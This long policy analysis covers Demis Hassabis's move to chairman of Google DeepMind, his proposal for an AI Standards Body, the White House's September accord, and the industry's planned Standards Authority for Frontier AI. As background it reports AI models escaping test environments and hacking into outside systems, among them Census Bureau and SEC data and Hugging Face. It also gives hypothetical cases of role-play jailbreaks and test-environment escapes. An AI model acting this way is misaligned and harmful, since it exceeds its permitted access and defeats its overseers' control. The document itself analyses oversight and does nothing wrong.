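Hassabis wrote to staff that AGI now felt "close at hand" and that he was handing over his daily duties to have "the time and space to focus on the big picture". In a post on X, which AFP quoted in eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026), he mentioned long-term strategy, scientific breakthroughs and his work at Isomorphic. He has always thought that improving human health should be AI's main use, and he wrote that the best way to prove AI's value would be to help "finally cure diseases like cancer".

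The memo alone is weak evidence that Hassabis chose to step back, because executives who lose their jobs often say they want to focus on the big picture. But Albergotti's sources, who knew how Hassabis was thinking, also said that nobody had pushed him out and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. When Albergotti interviewed him in June, Hassabis was uninterested in talking about Google's products, even the successful ones. Cai recalls that Reuters reported in 2025 that Hassabis had made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective for DeepMind, and that some people who had worked with him thought he often put science ahead of making money. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business.

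People who were less fond of his leadership also suggested that his heart was not in the job. One engineer told Nolan they had never seen Hassabis walk around the part of the office where the Gemini teams work, whereas Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was there and very hands-on. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California. Since his admirers and critics agree that his heart was not in the job, they are probably right.

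His case for science is a weaker explanation of why he stepped down as chief executive in August. He could have made the same case at any time since winning the Nobel Prize, and in July he still thought AGI was a few years away.

### Gemini's troubles

One DeepMind engineer linked the reshuffle to the trouble with Gemini, telling Nolan that when something at Google is doing badly, "their solution is to just do a huge reorg". The engineer said that the laboratory's problems might have sped up the shift of power to California, and that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Pichai did not blame anyone for the delays, but he wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work".

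Leaders at Google Cloud, which sells AI to businesses, were glad to see Kavukcuoglu take over, according to a person Cai describes as having direct knowledge. Kavukcuoglu had worked with them more than Hassabis had, and they expected him to make Gemini more of a product. Another source told Axios that he was also good at Google's internal politics and had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent model releases.

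Kavukcuoglu's promotion makes it difficult to see the change as a punishment for the late model, because if he was already closer to the releases, he was also closer to the delays. The Information argued that the news didn't mean much, because Kavukcuoglu had been running the laboratory day to day. Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, "as they have been for a while".

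More likely, Google wanted one person clearly in charge. Kavukcuoglu had been answering to Pichai for products and to Hassabis for research, which is awkward when a model is late and it is unclear who decides whether to ship it. With Dean and Vinyals also leaving, Google had to tell the remaining staff who was leading Gemini. This would explain the date better than anything in Hassabis's memo, even if Dean's plans and Hassabis's were unconnected, as Google insists. But the engineers who talked to Nolan did not claim to have been present when Pichai and Hassabis made the decision, and Google denies that it was about power.

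### More time for the watchdog

On the day of the announcement, *What Just Happened at Google DeepMind?*, from the newsletter TBPN, mentioned the July essay and speculated that it was connected to the new role, calling this "not crazy to assume."

There is some evidence for it. Hassabis wrote that he would keep working with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters", which could easily include international standards. Pichai's remark about his outside engagements and the Journal's account of his growing work on the safety organisation also support it. So does the end-of-year target he had given Axios, because to set up a national regulator in under six months and persuade the White House and several competitors to accept it, he would have needed to free up his time by August.

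Hassabis did not give the Standards Body as a reason for the move in the passages journalists quoted from his memo, although he had described it at length in public three weeks before. He talked about AGI in general and about curing disease. When the Journal asked about the move a week later, Google's spokesperson did not give the watchdog as the reason either. But "the future of AGI", one of the reasons the spokesperson did give, is vague enough to cover a watchdog, a new research programme or both.

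According to 凤凰网, the Journal's sources described what Hassabis was doing in the weeks before he stepped down, but they did not say this was why he left the role, and no later report has shown that it was. The handover probably began because it suited both Hassabis, who preferred science, and Pichai, who wanted models to reach products faster. Gemini's problems that summer probably influenced when they completed it. Hassabis most likely looked forward to having time for the watchdog, among other things.

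### What he gained and lost as an advocate

The most obvious benefit of the move was that it gave Hassabis more time. He could not easily spend a week in Washington as chief executive while his main product was months late, and his staff were already complaining that they never saw him. As chairman, he would have few people to manage and could travel and negotiate without raising questions about who was looking after Gemini. He would still have to spend some of that time on Isomorphic, where he had promised to do more.

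He also gave up some authority. Suppose the Standards Body told Google that, in its voluntary tests, a new Gemini model gave too much help with a dangerous virus. Before August, Hassabis could have ordered his laboratory to hold the model back, unless Pichai overruled him. Now Kavukcuoglu and Pichai would decide, while the cloud division waited to sell the model. Hassabis could advise them to wait, but presumably could do little more, because Google DeepMind is part of Google and not a separate company.

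The move weakens him a little in talks with other laboratories. Altman and Amodei run their companies and can promise to submit a model for testing, whereas Hassabis would need Pichai's agreement first. The move should not matter much for the general idea, because Google had published its own plan for an industry regulator in June and did not need him as chief executive to stand by it. It would matter more for the details, such as which model to hand over, when, and with how many of its safeguards removed.

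The people who praised the essay in July were responding to an offer by the serving head of a leading laboratory to put his own models through the tests. If he and Pichai had been discussing a new role for a long time, Hassabis may well have known by then that someone else would have to carry out that offer. He did nothing improper by signing with the title he held, but he benefited from it shortly before giving it up.

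After the move, Hassabis still works for Alphabet, chairs one of the laboratories the Standards Body would test, and runs an Alphabet company that uses AI in biology, one of the areas the tests would cover. By any sensible definition, he could not be one of the independent members he wanted on the body's board. To make his case as a disinterested scientist, he would have had to leave Alphabet altogether, as Dean left Google, though even Dean took money from Google.

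Google's competitive position that summer gives sceptics another reason for suspicion. A review of up to 30 days would most hurt a company with a new leading model ready to sell, and in July 2026 that was more likely to be OpenAI or Anthropic than Google. A coordinated slowdown, which Hassabis wanted the Standards Body to be able to arrange, would also have given Google time to catch up. Helping Google was probably not his motive, since he had been asking for outside oversight since 2014, including in years when DeepMind was ahead of almost everyone. Rivals could still reasonably have raised the objection, and his move to chairman does not resolve it.

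His influence inside Google is harder to judge. Pichai wrote that Hassabis would stay "closely connected" to Kavukcuoglu and the DeepMind teams. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that colleagues had very mixed views of the reshuffle and some wondered whether the chairmanship was a step towards easing Hassabis out of the company.

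## What the White House did with the idea, July to December 2026

The Standards Body was meant to work under federal oversight, so Hassabis needed the White House's support. For a few weeks in July, the plan's chances looked good. But by the end of September, President Trump had settled on a much looser approach, an accord in which AI companies promised to arrange their own checks.

### Bessent's plan for a regulator under the SEC

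On 17 July, three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models for safety, with input from industry. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, which carries Bloomberg's story, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. The regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. Wiles usually joins a policy debate only when it could hurt the president politically and needs many officials to coordinate, so her involvement showed that the idea had moved beyond the Treasury and that someone expected political trouble.

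Bessent's plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms, which were worried about AI-assisted hacking, and AI companies, which wanted no more surprises like those Anthropic and OpenAI had faced in June. Both industries would help set the safety standards. Hassabis had built his board around technical experts, so a strong role for the banks would have been a real change.

Bloomberg's sources could not say how the regulator would assess models, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. It is also unclear whether the regulator would have been part of the government. Bloomberg called it an "independent regulatory agency" but compared it to FINRA, which is private. Its legal status would have affected how much it could pay its engineers and whether it could block a model by itself.

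Bloomberg did not report whether companies would have to take part. It described the plan as closer to Trump's voluntary scheme of 2 June than to the export controls he used against Anthropic ten days later, which suggests that the regulator would not have made tests compulsory, at least at first.

The SEC would have been an awkward supervisor. It understands FINRA's work because brokers deal in securities, but an AI model is not a security, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were still privately held that July. The SEC employs many lawyers and accountants, but it would have had to hire or borrow experts in viruses and computer intrusions. Its main attraction was probably its long experience supervising a self-regulatory organisation.

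Bloomberg wrote that the plan broadly matched Hassabis's and that he would be in Washington the following week to lobby for his own. Bessent's version had already reached Wiles, so work on it must have begun before the essay came out.

The day Bloomberg's story came out, Moonshot released Kimi K3 in China, and shares in AI companies fell. In response, officials sped up their work on clearer rules for the industry. David Sacks, who still advised Trump on technology, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He called the Chinese model "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI models. A predictable regulator would have prevented some of the delays American companies suffered in June, but having no regulator might have prevented more of them. Bessent needed support for his plan from people who held each of these views.

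### Voluntary review from August

Meanwhile the administration was working on a less ambitious scheme, a voluntary framework for frontier models. In his June order, Trump had given the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design it. He put the Treasury, defence and homeland security secretaries in charge and told them to consult Wiles through the National Cyber Director, so her office was involved in both schemes.

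The arrangements that emerged in August provided for voluntary review before release, reportedly only for closed models. A closed model runs on its developer's own computers, so customers can use it but cannot download it. Hassabis had wanted the same rules for every frontier model, open or closed.

Leaving out open models has some practical advantages. Many of the best ones come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to show them to American officials first, and smaller American developers of open models would avoid the cost of a review. But nobody can switch off an open model after its release, the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5, so an early warning is most useful for these models. Without a review, officials might learn what an open model can do at the same time as criminals.

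The federal scheme also covered fewer dangers than Hassabis's proposal, because the June order applied only to hacking ability. CAISI could still test models for other dangers under its own voluntary agreements.

Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had criticised the June order, saying the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", in a statement quoted in Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. He was referring to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Warner had a partisan reason to make the comparison, but it is fair. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their safety tests. Trump's June order let the government examine the models themselves more closely,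 but only if the developer agreed.

### The draft order that stalled

The Information reported that another draft executive order on AI failed to win enough support inside the administration. It is unclear who opposed it or how much of Bessent's plan it contained. The administration's known disagreements may explain why the draft failed.

One factor is opposition to regulation in general. Vice President JD Vance spoke at the White House on 29 September in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Sacks had found merit in Hassabis's proposal because it would keep the government at a distance, so he may have been less keen on a regulator that reported to a federal commission.

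Rivalry between agencies is another possibility. People in Washington had told Kahn that the Commerce Department's testing office was losing influence. The Treasury was promoting a new regulator under the SEC that would have taken more of the office's work, giving Commerce a reason to object.

The draft's opponents may also have asked what an executive order would achieve. Trump could not use one to give the SEC authority over AI models, so a new regulator would have depended on the companies' consent until Congress acted. He could ask the companies for that consent directly, without creating a regulator. This is a guess, but it fits what he did next.

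### The executive order of 29 September

Trump signed two documents with easily confused names on 29 September. One was an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, describes the new phrase, abbreviated "SI", as the government's preferred term in official documents and communications. Trump also asked Congress to write the new name into law.

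The change of name could cause confusion later, though it has nothing to do with testing. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for the far more powerful AI that Connor Leahy wants governments to ban. The government's new usage also covers a chatbot that answers questions about passports. A member of Congress who wanted to regulate only the dangerous kind would need to define it carefully.

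### The September accord

The other document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was the administration's response to several months of AI safety incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models exceeded their intended limits, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In September, Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the SEC and tried to hack an Education Department website. Bessent had wanted the SEC to supervise AI companies.

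The accord has one page of text and a page of signatures, which Trump posted on his Truth Social network. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The risks to watch for include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
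- **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls are working.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

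This arrangement closely resembles how large American companies check their accounts. Managers run the financial controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm examines them, and a committee of independent directors hears from all of them. Unlike accountants, AI auditors have no detailed standards to audit against and no federal overseer like the one that has inspected public companies' audit firms since 2002. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so at first the companies would write the standards for their own audits.

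Six companies signed. Mascellino lists Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) names the same six companies, and *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) also gives the number as six. Some reports gave it as seven, perhaps because Trump signed too.

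Sam Altman and Hassabis, two of the people most closely associated with an outside watchdog, did not sign. Altman was giving the main speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Hassabis no longer ran Google DeepMind, and his boss committed Google. Microsoft, whose chief executive had endorsed Hassabis's essay in July, was not among the six either.

### Whether anyone can enforce it

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the companies committed to them without waiting for that.

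Existing law might cover a few kinds of bad behaviour. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it could pursue a signatory that advertised an audit that never took place. Investors could sue a listed company that misled them in the same way. But a company that quietly delayed its audit, or hired an undemanding auditor, would probably face little legal risk. The word "should" gives it plenty of leeway, and neither Mascellino nor Basu reports a deadline or a duty to publish the auditors' findings.

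On 13 October the Cato Institute published an article about a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" released by the White House and some leading AI companies. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a voluntary document that points towards a standard for self-regulation. It is probably the September accord, since the description fits and a second agreement of the same kind within two weeks would be surprising, but the different titles leave some doubt. Trump had just told the government to stop writing "AI", and the title Cato gives contains neither that term nor its replacement.

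### How close it came to the Standards Body

The table compares Hassabis's proposal with Bessent's draft and with what Trump finally agreed with the companies.

| | Standards Body | Bessent's draft plan | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | One outside body, with an independent majority on its board | A regulator reporting to the SEC | An outside auditor and independent directors at each company |
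| Testing before release | Up to 30 days before | Some assessment of models, method undecided | Controls during training and deployment, with no fixed test before release |
| Funding | Mostly industry, paid to the body | Undecided | No common fund, so presumably each company pays for its own checks |
| Required pass | Eventually, for the US market | Not reported | None |
| Power to slow development | Could coordinate a slowdown | Not reported | None |

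The fictional company Larkfield was about to release a model called Heron. Under Hassabis's plan, examiners tested Heron in May and found that an elaborate role-playing story could get it to help with a dangerous virus. If Larkfield had signed the accord instead, its own staff would have monitored Heron for that danger, and an outside auditor would have checked whether the monitoring worked. The auditor might have noticed that nobody had tried role-playing stories, and would then have told the board committee.

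That could work well if Larkfield's directors took the warning seriously. But the auditor might arrive in September, three months after the release, because nothing reported about the accord ties an audit to a launch date. The auditor would also assess Larkfield's controls rather than test Heron by attacking it. And if the directors decided the problem could wait, no outside body could keep Heron off the market, then or later.

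The accord is stronger than Hassabis's plan in one important respect, because it covers models during training, whereas the Standards Body would first see a model shortly before its release. If Heron 2 broke out of its test environment while Larkfield was still developing it, the company's controls should detect the escape and its directors should hear about it. Most of that summer's incidents happened during testing, so the signatories probably had this kind of failure most clearly in mind.

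The accord is weaker on independence. A single examiner that tests every leading model can notice when one company's safeguards are much worse than its competitors'. Six auditors working for six companies may never see each other's findings. Each would also know that its client could replace it. The independent directors are supposed to protect the auditor from this pressure, but they also have a duty to the company's shareholders.

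The accord does not include a coordinated slowdown, and a promise to meet and discuss best practices does not exempt the companies from antitrust law. Trump was unlikely to back a slowdown anyway. On the day he signed, he vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution.

### The arguments over the voluntary route

Supporters of the accord could point to the government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June. A compulsory system would put such powers on a firmer legal basis, but it would also give them to an administration whose supporters, as Basu notes, treat Amodei as a bogeyman. The accord gives officials no power to block a release, so they cannot use it to punish a company they dislike. Amodei had asked for legal protection against this kind of favouritism.

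The voluntary route was also quick, and it brought in xAI and Meta, which had been slower than their competitors to join such efforts. At least one of them would probably have resisted a bill with compulsory tests, and the bill might have taken years. Sacks wrote on X that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. At the ceremony, Huang argued that trust and innovation do not conflict, because companies earn trust by being safe.

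Londono considers the framework positive in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. His praise is notable because Frazier, his colleague at Cato, had objected that government supervision would make Hassabis's model slow. The accord has no government supervision, so it avoids this problem.

Critics doubted that a moral promise would hold. *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of other outlets' coverage, reports a Newsweek commentary that objected that AI cannot conceive of morality and that nobody associates morality with corporate boardrooms. The first objection does not apply, since the promise binds executives and not their models. The second is more serious, because the accord does nothing to relieve the competitive pressure that Thomas had described in April.

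On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. So OpenAI had people who noticed the danger, but no one who could make the executives listen. The board committee is the part of the accord that might help, because it gives the people running the controls a way to reach the directors. But it is unclear whether the directors would have overruled their executives in the middle of a race with Anthropic and Google.

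The accord has a precedent in the voluntary promises that seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made to President Biden in July 2023. One was to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts. The companies expanded their testing afterwards, but the promises did not prevent the incidents of 2026. The accord has better procedures for checking a company's work from day to day, but it seems to set a lower standard for testing before release than the companies promised in 2023.

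Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the solution. Both can support the same text because of its sentence about future laws. Amodei's reading seems better for anyone who shares Hassabis's view that AGI may be a few years away, since the accord would do little to stop a company that ignored its own auditors.

### The Super Intelligence Force and Congress

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) links the force to his meeting with the company leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

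If the administration ever wants to revive Hassabis's idea, two of the members already understand it well. Clayton supervised FINRA as SEC chair from 2017 to 2020, and Bessent helped to write the plan for an AI version of FINRA. But Vance prefers cooperation to regulation, and putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that Trump was thinking more about foreign threats than about product testing.

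Trump was not considering an international inspectorate. Around the time of the accord, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, even though The Star reported progress at his summit with President Xi. The comparison with the IAEA makes little sense if China, the main rival power, is not included. US allies could still adopt an American standard, but the administration had not yet created one.

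Congress could do what Trump had declined to do. Newsweek reported in late September that competition with China was producing unusually broad agreement on Capitol Hill about AI legislation, according to *Media Monitor*. But worry about China could support very different policies. It is a reason to protect American models from theft and to find out what they can do, and it is also Sacks's reason for not making companies wait for approval. The accord also gives opponents of compulsory tests a new argument, that the companies have already agreed to handle the problem themselves.

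Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the companies keep their promises, though they can look for a named auditor, a board committee with independent members, and published results. METR's October assessment of Anthropic comes close to the outside evaluation the accord describes, but it dealt with the pace of AI research more than safety controls. A company could apparently satisfy the accord without publishing such an assessment.

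Hassabis had told Axios in July that he hoped the Standards Body would be operating before the end of the year. The accord did not create a federally supervised examiner that could meet that date. Any standing body would have to come from the companies, and by September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly working on one.

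## The companies' plan for their own standards body, September to December 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a standards body with federal oversight, but turned to building their own after the White House's draft order stalled. The fullest account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Its unnamed sources blamed the delay on Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had publicly opposed the draft. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

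*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg also advised Trump against an industry standards body. Neither he nor Huang works for the administration, so it is still unclear which officials took their side. Both men signed the September accord a couple of weeks later, so they would apparently accept outside audits as long as they didn't come with a new regulator.

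The three companies were already talking before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for slower AI development and for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed the talks the next day. By then the industry was under pressure. During a security test, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. One researcher had just left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and a former Google DeepMind researcher soon gave a similar warning.

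On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), traces the idea to Hassabis's July proposal, but its wording leaves unclear whether OpenAI or the reporter credited him. Mark Thomas and Google had both published FINRA-style plans before Hassabis did, but his was the one that the heads of rival laboratories had publicly praised.

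Six days earlier, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had written that the company would work with other laboratories on a voluntary effort "with or without government support" (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He wanted developers to start by monitoring for models that pursue a goal in ways that break the limits people have set. OpenAI was therefore prepared to go ahead without the government at least two weeks before anyone reported that the new body would have no government oversight.

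### What the new body would do

On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. That timetable is close to the one Hassabis gave Axios in July, though he was describing a federally overseen organisation.

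The companies took FINRA as their model, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 describes four tasks:

- set standards for pre-release testing and support the outside organisations that carry it out
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how laboratories should carry out the safety promises they have already made
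- certify independent auditing organisations and the people who work for them.

The last task would fill a gap in the September accord, which left its auditors without detailed standards. A certificate from the Standards Authority could at least rule out auditors who knew nothing about AI or had a financial stake in the client. The third task could be just as useful, because many of the laboratories' promises are vague. Unless somebody sets a minimum, a company that promises outside testing can meet that promise by giving one contractor access for an afternoon.

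The working group has not decided whether the Standards Authority would test models itself, which was the body's main job in Hassabis's plan. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up with frontier models and want to supplement its tests. They have not agreed how to divide the work or avoid duplicating it. If the Standards Authority only wrote standards and certified auditors, it would be more like the regulator Google proposed in June, which would have begun mainly by checking paperwork.

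Membership is also undecided. The Standards Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round, though they could be included later if their models became capable enough. Thomas wanted a federal agency to decide which models need assessment, but the companies' plan does not include such an agency.

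The people under discussion for its senior posts show what kind of organisation the companies have in mind. 李 lists these names for posts such as chief executive and chair:

- Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist.

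The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not formally approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

The companies seem closer to Thomas, who wanted political skill on the board, than to Hassabis, who wanted Turing Award winners. A former secretary of state could call a senator or a chief executive and expect an answer. But Christiano's seat at the OpenAI Foundation would be an obvious conflict of interest if he advised on tests of OpenAI's models, however good his judgement.

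### FINRA without the SEC

The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects it and hears appeals against its decisions, and federal law requires most securities firms to join. The companies' plan has no equivalent of this, and Stan notes that the body's enforcement powers have not been set out.

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, joins the Standards Authority voluntarily. A certified evaluator finds that its new model, Heron 2, gives useful help with a dangerous virus, and the Standards Authority tells Larkfield to hold the model back. Larkfield resigns its membership and releases Heron 2 on schedule. It loses only its certificate, whereas a brokerage that left FINRA would lose the right to do most of its business.

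Losing a model's certificate could still hurt the company that made it, because a bank might refuse to buy the model or an insurer might charge the company more. American nuclear power has worked partly like this since 1979, when the companies that run the plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute inspects and rates plants, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. It is probably the most encouraging precedent for the AI companies' plan. But the nuclear industry also has a federal regulator that can shut a plant down, so operators have a strong reason to listen to the institute before the regulator gets involved.

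Contracts could also give the Standards Authority some power. Members could agree in advance to pay fines or to let it publish their test results, and a court could enforce those agreements. This would be fairly easy to set up and would improve the plan a good deal. But the contracts would not bind companies that never signed, and a member could still leave once its contract allowed.

Without the SEC's role, nobody outside the industry could overrule a weak standard. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all found a certain kind of monitoring expensive, they could leave it out of the Standards Authority's rules. A chair as well known as Rice might object in public, and the companies would not want her to resign, but this check depends on one person's willingness to speak out.

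Competition law is another difficulty. Rivals can usually agree on technical standards, such as how to run a test or report an incident. Agreeing to delay their products is legally much riskier, even for a good reason, and Thomas thought Congress would have to give them an exemption. Lehane wrote that the laboratories need shared standards for when development should slow or stop. If AGI is close, these standards would matter most, but they would also be the hardest for a private body to adopt without government backing.

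The companies do gain something by leaving the government out. A purely voluntary body avoids the constitutional problems of Thomas's and Hassabis's compulsory schemes, and the companies can set it up without waiting for Congress. Like the September accord, it also gives officials no new power to use against a company they dislike.

Voluntary rules can also become law later. The New York Stock Exchange policed its own members for more than a century before Congress put it under the SEC in 1934. Supporters of the Standards Authority could point out that the regulators had existing rules to build on. Critics could reply that Congress stepped in only after the crash of 1929, when the exchange's own discipline had proved inadequate.

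### The critics and OpenAI's answer

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive and former British deputy prime minister, also criticised self-regulation at the HumanX conference in Amsterdam, according to Stan. Meta disliked the companies' plan too, but reportedly because Zuckerberg was against having a standards body at all.

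Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post on 13 September he agreed that AI needs guardrails but questioned who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere competes with all three companies, so he would lose from rules that favoured them. His objection is still sound, because the three largest sellers of a product would decide what counts as safe. Some people in the industry share his worry that the Standards Authority could shut developers of open models out of the process.

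A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that Thomas had suggested as a home for the regulator, told The Information that such organisations may not solve the problem, and that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about AI by creating a new institution. The Forum's history supports this view. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023 to work on safety and common standards, and three years later three of the four were planning a stronger body with much the same purpose.

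Lehane's post addressed the criticism that Gates and Clegg made, though it came out before their remarks. He wrote that industry standards would "complement—not replace" compulsory federal rules, and he urged Congress to pass a law before it adjourned. OpenAI wanted that law to apply only to the few well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems.

He also announced that OpenAI was supporting four Californian bills that had passed the legislature and were awaiting the governor's decision. SB 813 is the bill on independent verification that Thomas had criticised, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. The other two deal with children's use of chatbots and with the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously supported some of these bills, and said it had changed its position because of the recent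 jump in AI's abilities.

This is better evidence of good faith than a general call for regulation, because AB 1405 would bind the auditors that the Standards Authority hopes to certify. Lehane hoped that if enough states adopted similar rules, Congress would eventually make them national. That could give the industry's standards some legal force without the White House's help. But he also wrote that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules and that democratically accountable standards should replace this system, which is much the same criticism Gates and Clegg could have made of the Standards Authority.

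Google and Anthropic were also settling for less than they had asked for. Google's June paper included a federal overseer, and Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a release. That makes it believable that the companies dropped the overseer because Washington would not provide one. But this explanation reflects well on the companies, and its unnamed sources may include their employees.

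### The international stage

Hassabis had hoped that an American body would lead to shared international standards. Three events in late September were at least steps in that direction. On 21 September OpenAI asked the United States to lead other countries in developing global standards for frontier models. The next day 21 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement calling for international oversight of frontier AI. On 23 September Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and he called for national and international standards.

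OpenAI's proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, is the most detailed of these. It says that one of the company's goals is to build an automated AI researcher while keeping people involved. OpenAI was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors, because people might lose the ability to oversee research they no longer understood. The company wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe.

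The standards would cover three subjects, according to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026). The first is how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much of a company's research AI does by itself. The second is human oversight, such as which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person. The third is how to classify and report incidents, using severity levels shared by every country. An OpenAI official said that incidents should include failures in testing as well as in the real world, according to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026).

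CAISI would coordinate the work with industry bodies and with the AI safety institutes of ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. China is not among them. The Standards Authority could presumably be the American industry body. OpenAI said that its standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to put them into law.

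Altman had asked for much more in July, when he wanted a forum that, according to Axios, would certify countries and companies and have some way to make them comply. In September OpenAI compared its proposal to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their own authority. OpenAI did not explain the change. The newer version would be much easier for the Trump administration to accept, since it leaves every country free to ignore the results.

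None of these three initiatives creates a body resembling the IAEA. An AI equivalent would need a binding agreement between governments, inspectors with the right to enter laboratories or data centres, and a body to which they could report countries that refuse. The joint statement calls for oversight but does not set up an inspectorate. Altman addressed the Council that receives the IAEA's reports of non-compliance, but his speech did not commit any government, or even OpenAI, to anything.

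The closest similarity is in reporting accidents. Since 1990 nuclear authorities have rated events on a seven-level scale that the IAEA helped to develop, with Chernobyl at the top, and OpenAI's common severity levels would serve a similar purpose for AI. After Chernobyl, governments also agreed to a treaty requiring countries to quickly warn others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. On the weekend before OpenAI published its proposal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed a comparable arrangement in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

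That would be a modest agreement, but it would include China, which OpenAI's network of institutes would not. It would also work without inspectors, as long as each government knew what was happening inside its own laboratories. Its prospects are unclear because Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety around the end of the month.

### Hassabis's part since August

Hassabis appears to have contributed little publicly since he became chairman. In September he supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, as did Altman and Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times. This fits his earlier remarks at Davos about a pause and in the July essay about a coordinated slowdown.

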